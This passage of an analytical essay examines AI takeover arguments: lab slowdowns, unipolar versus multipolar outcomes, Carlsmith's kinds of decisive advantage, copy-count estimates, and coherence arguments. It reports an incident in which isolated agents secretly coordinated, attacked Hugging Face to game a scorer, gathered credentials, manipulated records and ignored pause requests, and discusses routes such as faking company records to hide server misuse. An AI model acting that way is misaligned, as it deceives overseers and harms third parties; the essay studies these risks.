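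On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company used the time to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic did all this in the month it first sold shares to the public. This is the best evidence so far that a company under commercial pressure will slow down before something goes wrong.

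Anthropic lost part of its lead because of the delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking article about the announcement, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

Anthropic also said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström objected that 14 days was hopelessly inadequate. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) supposes that AI goes through six more generations once it starts improving itself without human help. Six 14-day waits would total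 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total between a year and a year and a half. The waits would slow progress by less than these totals, because people and older models could continue the research in the meantime. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as a first small step, and Diario TI reports that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

These events rule out the strongest version of the premise, that competition always prevents a company from stopping to correct a known fault. They fit a weaker version, in which companies stop for as long as their lead allows. In a 2022 discussion, Christiano guessed that concern about AI would delay development by three to six months if the danger looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical case where AI turned out to be very dangerous. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or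 two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's postponement so far is about a tenth of a year, and Amodei does not expect companies to make up the difference without a law that applies to all of them.

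## One dominant AI system or many

A race between companies should produce several AI systems of similar strength, yet the classical argument ends with one system in control of everything. That can happen only if one competitor gets so far ahead that the others no longer matter, and fast takeoff is the argument's reason to expect such a lead.

### Why the classical argument expects one winner

The first AI able to seize power would have a reason to do so quickly, because a second one could interfere with its plans, whatever they were. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein build a simple model of this situation in their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*. The outcome depends on three lengths of time: how far the second system lags behind the first, how long the first needs to prepare an attack, and how long the second needs to prepare a defence. One system ends up dominant if the first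 can prepare its attack in less time than the lag and the second's preparation combined.

Suppose the second system finishes its takeoff 60 days after the first, an attack takes 6 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. The first system is ready to attack 6 days after its takeoff ends, but the second has no defence until day 63, so the first wins. If the second system is only 15 days behind and an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second has its defence ready on day 18 and both survive.

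The length of the takeoff makes no difference in this model, because both systems go through one and a longer takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally. But a given lead matters much more in a fast takeoff. If takeoff lasts three weeks, a project two months behind has at most human-level AI when its rival has superintelligence, which might need only days to attack. If takeoff lasts ten years, systems two months apart are nearly equal in ability, and the leader would probably need far longer to prepare a successful attack. The model also leaves out human efforts to detect and disable dangerous systems, and people could do much more of this in ten years than in three weeks.

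Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that attacks may well be quicker to prepare than defences, at least when neither side invests much. If an attacker and a defender each have time to find one flaw in the defender's software, the defender is safe only if both find the same one. With more resources, the defender can find and repair most of the flaws and may gain the advantage. A front-runner is therefore more likely to win if it attacks before its rivals have invested heavily in defence.

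### How large a lead would be enough

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project might win even if takeoff lasted years. He started from Paul Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Several times in the past 300 years, Kokotajlo claimed, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. For instance, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead would be between about four months and three years.

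A project could get such a lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. It could use every public discovery and keep its own secret, which would give it more ideas to work with than anyone else. Kokotajlo thought an AI company with rich backers could keep its secrets for long enough. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to build its first bomb. He estimated at least a 30% chance that one project in a takeoff of this kind would be able to take control if it chose to.

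He later found a serious mistake in this argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage) explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second is still three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides 90% of both cars' acceleration, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. The wind represents public research that every project can use.

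For example, suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year, and a lead of 30 years, or 3,000 ideas, would be enough for conquest. A company is one year ahead, with 100 secret ideas, when progress becomes a hundred times faster. If the company keeps its one-year lead, it is now 10,000 ideas ahead, over three times as many as it needs. If most progress comes from public research and the company still has only its 100 secret ideas, its lead shrinks to less than four days.

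Kokotajlo concluded that spreading research among many projects automatically makes it much harder for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage. He still thought such an advantage was possible, and guessed that a single company would probably be far enough ahead if it did 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also pointed out that small organisations sometimes gain control of large ones. A company whose AI had already taken it over could not defeat the United States in a war, but it might gain influence over the government by lobbying.

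Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which would put current leads near the bottom of Kokotajlo's range. Leads that small would be enough to produce a single winner only if progress became about a hundred times faster than in the Industrial Revolution and the leader stayed months ahead throughout. A single winner is therefore possible without fast takeoff, but it is much harder to justify expecting one.

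### Other routes to a decisive advantage

Kaj Sotala, a researcher then working with the Foundational Research Institute, argues in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) that superintelligence matters because it would include the abilities an AI needs to take control. He argues that an AI with only those abilities, which he calls crucial capabilities, would be just as dangerous. His examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Like Collier, he thinks how capable an AI would need to be depends on the world around it.

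People might also give an AI the power it needs, either under competitive pressure, as in Critch's story, or because they trust it. An AI that officially only gives advice could even be in control if its advice had never been wrong and no employee wanted to risk their job by ignoring it. In one of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows an AI strategy adviser's recommendations and becomes too powerful for society to restrain. Code written by the adviser secretly sabotages other AI projects until Google is the dominant world power.

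These routes can combine. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, notes that an AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power might later find a way to become far more powerful suddenly. Having several routes makes the danger less dependent on any one of them, but Sotala does not estimate how likely each is. In the Google scenario, sabotage keeps rivals from catching up, as fast takeoff does in the classical argument. The scenario is plausible only if those rivals, with capable AI of their own, would fail to notice the sabotage.

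### Carlsmith's four kinds of decisive advantage

AI systems could also defeat humans without any one of them defeating the others. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, distinguishes four kinds of decisive advantage by how many AI agents are involved and whether they work together. Each kind could create its own critical try.

The first is a unilateral advantage, in which one AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other. Catastrophe then requires only that this agent try. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, has this advantage. Carlsmith thinks people should aim never to let any agent gain it, by keeping power (including the power of AI) widely distributed and by continually improving defences.

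He counts copies of a model as one agent if they share a common origin and want the same outcomes for the world. A thousand copies that all want to fill the world with paperclips are therefore one agent, but a thousand copies that each want to save themselves are not, because their aims conflict. Systems from different companies are separate agents even if their goals are similar.

A group of AI agents has a coordination advantage if its members could take over by working together and are able to coordinate. This leads to catastrophe only if every agent needed for the takeover chooses to join. Suppose Agent A is a superhuman hacker, and people use Agents B, C and D to stop it from breaking into everything. None of the four can take over alone, but if B, C and D side with A, nobody is left to stop them. People could reduce this danger by relying less on AI agents as guards. Carlsmith suggests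 using software that isn't an agent, tools whose properties people can verify, and kinds of defence that are easier than attack. Another precaution is to deny the agents any channel that people cannot monitor, though he doubts this would work against highly superintelligent agents. He thinks some group will probably gain a coordination advantage if AI development continues unabated.

Agents might also end human control by seeking power at about the same time without any agreement, which Carlsmith calls a short-term correlation advantage. Christiano's influence-seeking story is an example, since one emergency gives many systems a reason to defect. Carlsmith adds that other agents might join in to get a share of what the first might win. Preventing the agents from communicating would not help, so Carlsmith considers this harder to avoid than a coordination advantage. People would need to be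 able to recover from many failures at once, perhaps by keeping essential services that can run without AI agents.

A long-term correlation advantage involves the same kind of uncoordinated power-seeking over a longer period. In Carlsmith's example, Agent A escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country. Some time later, Agent B does the same in another country and may not even know about A. If this happens often enough and people cannot reverse it, people eventually lose control, even if the agents are competing with each other. The agents' choices can be more loosely connected because they don't have to happen close together. But people also have longer to respond. If six months pass between the two escapes, they may have dealt with Agent A before Agent B gets out.

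A unilateral advantage needs only one agent to have the wrong aims, but the other kinds need several, so an argument that starts from many AI systems must also show that several of them would have the wrong aims. Carlsmith points out that groups of people already have something like these joint advantages. A country's soldiers could probably overthrow its government if enough of them acted together. He asks how much our confidence that they won't depends on their good intentions, and whether the other things that restrain them would also restrain AI. For example, soldiers differ in their loyalties and judgements, while AI agents trained the same way may not.

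### Whether many systems are safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a world with many superintelligences would probably be safer than one with a single superintelligence. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. With one dominant system, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. With many systems, about 10% will almost certainly be aligned, and these can defend human interests. People might also keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

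Whether this is better depends on how many aligned systems people need. The table shows the chance that enough of ten systems are aligned if each has a 10% chance of being aligned. In the middle column, there is a 50% chance that shared training makes all ten aligned or all ten misaligned, and a 50% chance that each system's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Aligned systems needed | All ten independent | Shared training settles it half the time | Shared training always settles it |
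|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 18% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| At least 5 | 0.2% | 5% | 10% |

If one or two aligned systems can protect people, ten independent systems are much better than one. If protection takes three or more, a single system is the better gamble, though still a poor one. With thousands of independent systems, the aligned share will be very close to 10%, so people are almost certainly safe if a much smaller share can protect them and almost certainly unsafe if protection takes a much larger one. The thought experiment therefore favours many systems only if a small minority can restrain the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise that people need a "critical mass" of aligned systems, but their example does not show how large that must be.

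The case for many systems is stronger if developers are better at alignment. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a takeover needs at least five misaligned systems out of ten. If the systems are independent, the chance of having that many is about 0.2%, compared with 10% for a single dominant system. If, half the time, shared training causes all ten to be aligned or misaligned together, the chance rises to 5%. If a takeover needs all ten, the chance is one in ten billion for independent systems, but still 5% with that shared training.

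Having several AI systems protects people only to the extent that the systems are independent, and even ten may have very little independence if companies use similar methods or copy one another's models. In an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast that Rodriguez wrote up, Kokotajlo imagines up to five companies, each running one to three of its smartest AIs in a million copies, and says "basically 10 minds" would then make almost every decision. Ten would overstate the number of independent systems if the companies' training methods tend to produce the same faults.

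Some disasters need only one misaligned system, so adding more systems makes them more likely. Sotala defines a major strategic advantage as enough power to threaten a global catastrophe that kills at least ten million people, even if the AI could not take control of the world. If each of ten systems has an independent 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one is misaligned is about 65%. Shared training would lower this figure, because the systems' faults would tend to occur together or not at all.

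Rivalry can also push a misaligned system into a takeover attempt that will probably fail, as when a weak AI expects stronger ones to replace it. In a scenario Sotala calls "The wars of the desperate AIs", many systems make such attempts, and some cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. These failures could serve as an early warning, but they could also weaken the institutions needed to deal with the next attempt.

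Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that superintelligences might fight each other for a long time, and that the fighting could wipe out humanity as a side effect even if many of the systems were aligned. They call their preference for many systems tentative, and accept that someone who thinks lasting conflict is likely enough might reasonably prefer to gamble on a single system.

### What happened at Hugging Face

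When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers had a rare chance to see how a large number of AI agents behave together outside a planned experiment. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a difficult test of hacking ability, and meant to keep them apart. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

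The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, which the investigators estimated were about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. As a result, the group reached several goals that the investigators thought a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached. But the agents also got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to pause.

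The accounts differ mostly in emphasis about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI names cheating as a main driver in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and describes agents that were stuck on their tasks looking for solutions on outside services. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept cheating, rather than to steal answers. Many agents had already obtained their answer improperly and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI also reports this. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that the agents tried to manipulate their own records but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

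Neither account suggests that the agents were trying to take control for its own sake, but OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting credentials that might be useful to the group. This is a modest example of instrumental convergence, since the original goal was only to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they tended to help their peers.

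Carlsmith's suggestions for preventing a coordination advantage include cutting off communication, and in this case agents that were supposed to be isolated found each other within hours. However, OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than it uses for its products. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, but it suggests that better monitoring might have prevented the attack even though isolation failed.

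The incident also shows why 700 agents should not count as 700 independent judgements. Greenblatt reports that it mainly involved one internal OpenAI model, and that a second, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. But common training doesn't fully determine what each copy does, since some agents refused to take part and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents also influenced one another. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company. Another agent then posted a go-ahead on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Agents that begin with different judgements can therefore make the same mistake, so a few dissenting systems are a less reliable check on the others. The independent investigation did not cover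 whether the agents would have joined in something more harmful.

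## Whether AI no smarter than the best humans could be enough

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not superintelligent, but as a group they probably got further than one of them could have alone. Groups matter little in the classical argument, because it assumes a single system with abilities that no human defence can match. Without such abilities, AI would need some other advantage over people, and writers have worked out the advantage of numbers in the most detail.

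### Three meanings of "no smarter than humans"

The phrase can describe each AI system separately, all AI systems together, or a mixture of very uneven abilities.

Even if each AI is only about as able as a skilled human, there may be very many of them. A hundred million AIs that each work as well as a good engineer could do far more than any company or army.

It is much more restrictive to assume that all AI systems together are only as capable as humanity than to assume that no single system is smarter than the best humans, because the first assumption also limits how many systems there are, how fast they run and how well they cooperate. Under that assumption, a takeover would resemble a coup, in which a minority wins by surprise or because its opponents fail to unite.

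Current AI systems have uneven abilities, exceeding experts at some tasks and falling short of them at others. A commenter on *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* suggests that by the time AI is 10% better than people at slow conceptual thinking, it might be 1,000% better at work that many copies can do quickly in parallel. Such an AI could already have what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, such as hacking or manipulation. An argument for catastrophe that doesn't require superintelligence may therefore still depend on narrower superhuman abilities.

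The argument from numbers tries to do without even that. It assumes only that each system is at human level.

### Counting the copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He leaves aside whether AIs would ever want to attack people and asks who would win if they did, assuming that they cooperated and that each could do whatever a person could do while working remotely at a computer.

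His answer depends on how many AIs there would be. As in Davidson's model of takeoff, the copies run on the hardware that trained the system, so their number follows from one division:

copy-years = training computation ÷ (computation per copy per second × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky takes his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain and other biological benchmarks to estimate what human-level AI would require. He assumes 10³⁰ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) to train the system and 10¹⁴ per second to run one copy. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years. Hardware that did the training in a year could run about 317 million copies for the next year. If it did the training in 100 days, it could run more than a billion copies at once.

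Karnofsky compares several hundred million AI copies with the US armed forces, which they would outnumber by more than a hundred to one, and with the world's working-age population, of which they would make up 5–10%. These headcounts understate the copies' labour, because each copy can work 168 hours a week. Matching them would take about 1.3 billion people working 40 hours a week.

Neither input is well established, and the answer changes in proportion to each:

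| Change to Karnofsky's inputs | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|
| None | 317 million |
| Training takes a tenth as much computation | 32 million |
| Each copy needs ten times as much (Cotra's central estimate) | 32 million |
| Both of the above | 3 million |
| Better software halves what each copy needs | 634 million |

Karnofsky chose inputs that fit human-level AI arriving around 2036. He says Cotra's central estimates would imply even more copies, because they put its arrival later, when developers would use more computation to train it. He also expects the first copies to earn money, rent more hardware and make the software more efficient, which could quickly raise their number to billions.

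A commenter under the LessWrong version of *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* checked the argument without relying on comparisons to the human brain. A language model usually processes most of its training text once, and generating a given amount of text takes roughly as much compute as training on it. The compute used to train a model could therefore generate about as much text as the model was trained on, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 was trained on a significant share of all the text on the internet. The commenter concluded that the number of AI copies would indeed explode, but expected it to level off as developers ran out of new text, after which the copies would get better instead of more numerous.

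### An estimate from real systems

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* makes a similar estimate for an existing system. Using OpenAI's hardware and usage figures, it estimates that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day in 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would match the thinking of about 80 million people. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. At that rate, its output would match the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two approaches gives a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

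OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, to run its models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world has the equivalent of around 20 million. If all of these chips ran models the way OpenAI's did, they would do the work of about 290 million people, which is close to Karnofsky's number. But he imagines a single developer with that many copies, whereas reaching 290 million would take every AI chip in the world. The figures of 7 million and 290 million also count only work that GPT-5 could already do, so they don't represent that many human-level AIs.

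The estimated number of workers also depends heavily on the method. Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's computing capacity by an estimate of the brain's, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which gives only about 100,000 workers. Karnofsky's brain estimate of 10¹⁴ would give just over a million.

### Why the first human-level systems might be few

Since 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them compute for longer before they answer. If the first human-level AI depends heavily on this, each copy will be expensive to run. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* gives an example. Suppose a company has $15 million worth of computing power an hour, a top human expert costs $300 an hour, and an AI of equal ability costs ten times as much. The company can run 5,000 copies, which do the work of 20,000 experts because they work about four times as many hours as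 people do. That would be a formidable research institute, but 20,000 is far fewer than Karnofsky's hundreds of millions.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also concludes that the extra computation would reduce the number of copies that could run at once. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the first human-level models would have less impact if developers used the extra computation to run them for users, but the consequences could be very different if developers used it inside the laboratory to train better models.

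Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* finds it odd to assume that a company would devote its training hardware to running copies, and expects companies to use most of their hardware to serve customers. This may not matter much for Karnofsky's purposes, because copies that work for customers still count, and he expects most copies to spread through the economy this way.

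Scarcity might not last long in any case. In the worked example, if efficiency improved fiftyfold in a year, the 20,000 experts would become a million. According to that essay, scarcity could last three months or less, and by the end of it the company could run substantially superhuman systems for what the human-level ones had cost. This is a problem for the argument from numbers, because by the time there were enough human-level AIs to overwhelm people, the best AIs would probably be beyond human level. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes something similar, with a leading company able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its hardware by the end of 2027. A world with hundreds of millions of AIs, none of them better than the best humans, may be only a brief stage if it happens at all, which makes Karnofsky's scenario less realistic but doesn't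 make the future any safer.

### What the copies would still need

People could respond to a hostile population of AIs by switching off the servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property they control where they can run servers, do research and build equipment without interference. They might use deceit, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later to recruit people who would rent the servers in their own names. They might instead exploit weaknesses in their company's security, so that its records showed them doing their jobs while they used the machines for something else. If they already operated drones or other weapons, they could defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

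Spies, smugglers and insurgents have done similar things, so none of this is beyond human ability, though doing all of it at once would be harder. The larger the population of AIs, the more likely one of them is to make a mistake that gives the rest away. Karnofsky expects small incidents in which people catch an AI stealing or lying, but doubts that these would stop the world from using AI. He compares the AIs to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids hopeless attacks until it sees a real chance of winning.

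Turning intelligence into money and weapons quickly would also be difficult. A commodity-trading firm that gained a million employees overnight would first have to work out what they should do and how to keep them from getting in each other's way. A new drug or machine needs physical prototypes, trials and official approval, and extra thinking does little to shorten these steps. Software and financial trading would be faster, so AIs might get rich long before they could equip an army.

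Rivalry between states could make it easier for hostile AIs to obtain a headquarters. Governments that regard human-level AI as a military asset may put it in guarded sites that have their own power supply and are designed to survive sabotage and missile attack. Those sites would suit hostile AIs well. Officials used to looking for foreign spies might not think to look for a threat from the AI they were guarding.

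The strongest practical objection is that AIs would need supplies. A commenter on LessWrong argued that AIs that destroyed civilization would also destroy the power stations they run on. They would need robots able to work in mines, factories and power plants, and such robots did not exist. Another commenter replied that the AIs could use existing chips and scrap for decades while they rebuilt. The first answered that even this would take an economy the size of a city, with at least many thousands of human-like robots, and guessed that a million would be enough. On this view, human-level AI could not safely get rid of people until robots had become common. But it might not have to get rid of them. Dictators depend on millions of people they could not replace, and AIs with enough human allies might rule the same way.

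Finally, the copies would have to agree with one another. Karnofsky assumes this at the start, and much of his conclusion depends on it. He argues that a balance of power between companies and governments would not protect people, because what matters is the total strength of AIs compared with humans. That is true only if the AIs take the same side. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that most ways for AIs to establish trust would also help people to supervise them. For example, if AIs plot by email, a person can pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Karnofsky, who apparently wrote the reply himself, said that reliable supervision of this kind should not be taken for granted, and that he had only meant to show what AIs could do if they tried.

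He thinks human-level AI could also be dangerous if people kept it to a tiny part of the world's hardware, because a single AI that escaped would find plenty of computers to copy itself onto and little competition for them. His colleague Carl Shulman calls this situation "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." The danger would then depend on whether one AI could break out and persuade a few people to help it.

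### What current systems can do

Researchers have tested AI on several of the skills this would take. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI, built a simulated company network in which a complete cyberattack takes 32 steps. With a budget of 10 million tokens each, GPT-4o (released in 2024) completed fewer than two steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) completed almost ten. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the entire attack in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows what AI can do to a poorly guarded company.

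Another of the institute's projects, RepliBench (2025), broke self-replication into smaller skills, such as renting computers, stealing a model's files and keeping a copy running. The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. It struggled to get past identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Models have improved greatly since then, but the difficulty of identity checks depends partly on how strict people choose to make them.

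AI may already be better than experts at persuasion. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donating to a cause is very different from helping to overthrow a government, but an AI that needed human allies would have to find only a few willing people among the many it could talk to.

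These results fit a picture of AI with uneven abilities much better than one of AI at human level in everything. They also measure skills one at a time, and nobody has tested whether an AI can combine them for months while people are looking for it.

### What the defenders can do

Collier thinks no particular level of intelligence is enough for AI to win, because the outcome also depends on the opposition. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she adds that when AI exceeds experts but cannot take over alone, much would depend on how people, including those with their own AI, choose to respond. A population of AI copies that could defeat a world with weak computer security and AI-controlled armed drones might fail in a world where AI did not control the drones.

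In her list of counterarguments, Grace doubts that intelligence alone brings much power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might spend the day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the knowledge, tools and cooperation of millions of other people. There is therefore little reason to expect an AI somewhat more intelligent than a human to have better technology than society does. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the century's most gifted mathematicians, working on it.

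This objection is strong against a story in which one slightly superhuman system outwits the world, but weaker against Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs form a society of their own. Grace allows that AI systems might together outperform a large number of people, and guesses that AI would be better than humans at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating.

Grace's other doubts apply more directly to Karnofsky's argument. In her view, the power people get from society depends on what society lets them do. AIs may have no right to own property, vote or hold office, and the money they earn will normally go to their owners. Karnofsky imagines hundreds of millions of highly paid AI workers amassing a fortune, but on Grace's account that fortune would belong to the company that owns the AIs. To take it, they would have to steal it or deceive the company, which would give people a chance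 to notice.

Grace also points out that people will have AI tools, so the relevant comparison is between AI and humans who use AI. If the difference is small, employers may prefer a trustworthy person with good tools to a system whose aims they cannot check. Competition weakens this argument, because an employer who pays for that reassurance may lose business to one who does not. Karnofsky would say that people's own AI tools might side with other AIs against them, so the argument again depends on whether the AIs would cooperate with each other.

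Grace thinks that how much new thinking AI adds is an empirical question, which the usual argument leaves open. If AI at first does a tiny fraction of the world's mental labour and takes decades to do most of it, people will have long experience of dealing with its attempts to gain power. The calculation of copies is an attempt to estimate how much AI would add. Grace's gradual picture looks right for a while if the copies do the work of 20,000 experts, but not if they do the work of 300 million.

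### History as a guide

A defender of the classical argument can answer each of these practical difficulties by saying that a superintelligence would find a way around it. *But AI is Different*, a 2026 post, criticizes this move. It notes that people have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, which suggests that they could control AI. The usual reply is that superintelligence would be far more capable and more alien than any human population. The post calls such replies "self-sealing" because anyone can imagine a future system powerful enough to invalidate any comparison with the past.

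Whether or not this criticism is right, someone who no longer assumes that AI will have superhuman abilities can't make the reply. If AIs are no more capable than people, what people have managed in similar positions becomes relevant again.

The record of human groups overthrowing those in power depends on which groups AIs are compared to. Enslaved people have rarely won their freedom by revolt, and the Haitian Revolution is famous partly because it is an exception. The Spanish conquistadors, helped by local allies and disease, defeated empires that vastly outnumbered them. About half of the military coup attempts that political scientists have counted since 1950 succeeded. Unarmed AIs with watchful owners would be in a position more like that of enslaved people, while AIs that ran a country's armed forces would be more like its officers. This record also covers only attempts, and most groups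 that could rebel never try.

One commenter under the post, who claims to be an autonomous AI agent and admits to having a stake in the matter, says that putting AI into a historical category is as hard to justify as taking it out of one. Another says that the history of electricity and television can't settle whether AI will automate all mental work, since AI has a much clearer way to do that. Both are right that history doesn't settle the matter, but because of it Karnofsky has to identify particular differences between AIs and earlier rebels, not just appeal to greater intelligence. Some of the differences he relies on are fairly concrete. AIs can multiply as fast as their owners buy chips, they can read nearly everything people have published, and copies of one model start with the same training.

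A LessWrong commenter observed that the losers in human conquests often survived, partly because the winners wanted their labour. Once robots could do that work, victorious AIs would no longer have that reason to keep people alive. The same robots would also remove the strongest practical obstacle to a takeover, so human-level AI would be more likely to win and more dangerous if it did.

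## Dangerous goals without expected-utility maximization

AI systems strong enough to take control are a threat only if enough of them would try to take it. In the classical argument, almost any capable AI would try, because it maximizes expected utility and more resources help it do that. Even Bostrom's agent, whose goal is to make 32 paperclips, keeps gathering resources. Anyone who drops this premise needs another reason to expect AI systems to seek power, and also has to ask how much they would seek.

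### Why anyone expects a maximizer

The usual reason starts from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose an agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or values them equally.
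- Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third lottery instead.

There is then a way to give every outcome x a number u(x) so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

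EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here each p is the probability of an outcome. The scale is fixed except for its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale.

The theorem doesn't show that any real agent meets the conditions. Coherence arguments are meant to fill this gap by showing that an agent that violates the conditions will lose out. Suppose an AI that buys for a company prefers supplier A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay €1 to switch to a supplier it prefers. Starting with C, it pays to move to B, then to A, then back to C, and ends up €3 poorer with the supplier it had at the start. Yudkowsky and others have argued that a sufficiently capable AI would avoid this kind of exploitation, so it would look to people like an expected-utility maximizer.

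Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that the theorem is compatible with any behaviour. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to every possible history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Nobody can exploit this robot, and it is harmless. A maximizer becomes dangerous when it values states of the world that more resources would help it bring about, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that. Shah accepted that AI might pursue goals for other reasons, such as people wanting to build it that way.

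The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows what coherence arguments claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about exploitation, and an agent can violate its completeness condition without being exploitable. Suppose an agent cannot rank a week in Rome against a week in Kyoto, even when €50 is added to either. It doesn't value them equally, because then the extra €50 would decide its preference. If the agent starts with Rome and €50, it might swap this for Kyoto and then swap Kyoto for Rome alone, losing €50. It can avoid this loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It gave up Rome with €50, so it would refuse Rome alone. This rule protects the agent from exploitation, even though no single scale of value describes its preferences.

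Adam Bales, another philosopher, also concluded in the same year that the argument from exploitation fails, though he thought the way it fails was a useful guide to modelling advanced AI. In addition, an agent with inconsistent preferences loses money only if it meets someone able to exploit them, and accepting a small loss may be better for it than overhauling everything it values.

An agent that tries to become more consistent may also fail. Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers the value of oranges to match pears. Its preferences are still circular. She suspects that such repairs fail less often than they succeed, but points out that nobody has measured how strongly or quickly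 the pressure toward consistency acts on a real system.

Coherence arguments therefore support only the expectation that capable AI won't keep making the same serious mistake. This is much weaker than the premise of the classical argument.

### Planning and strategic awareness

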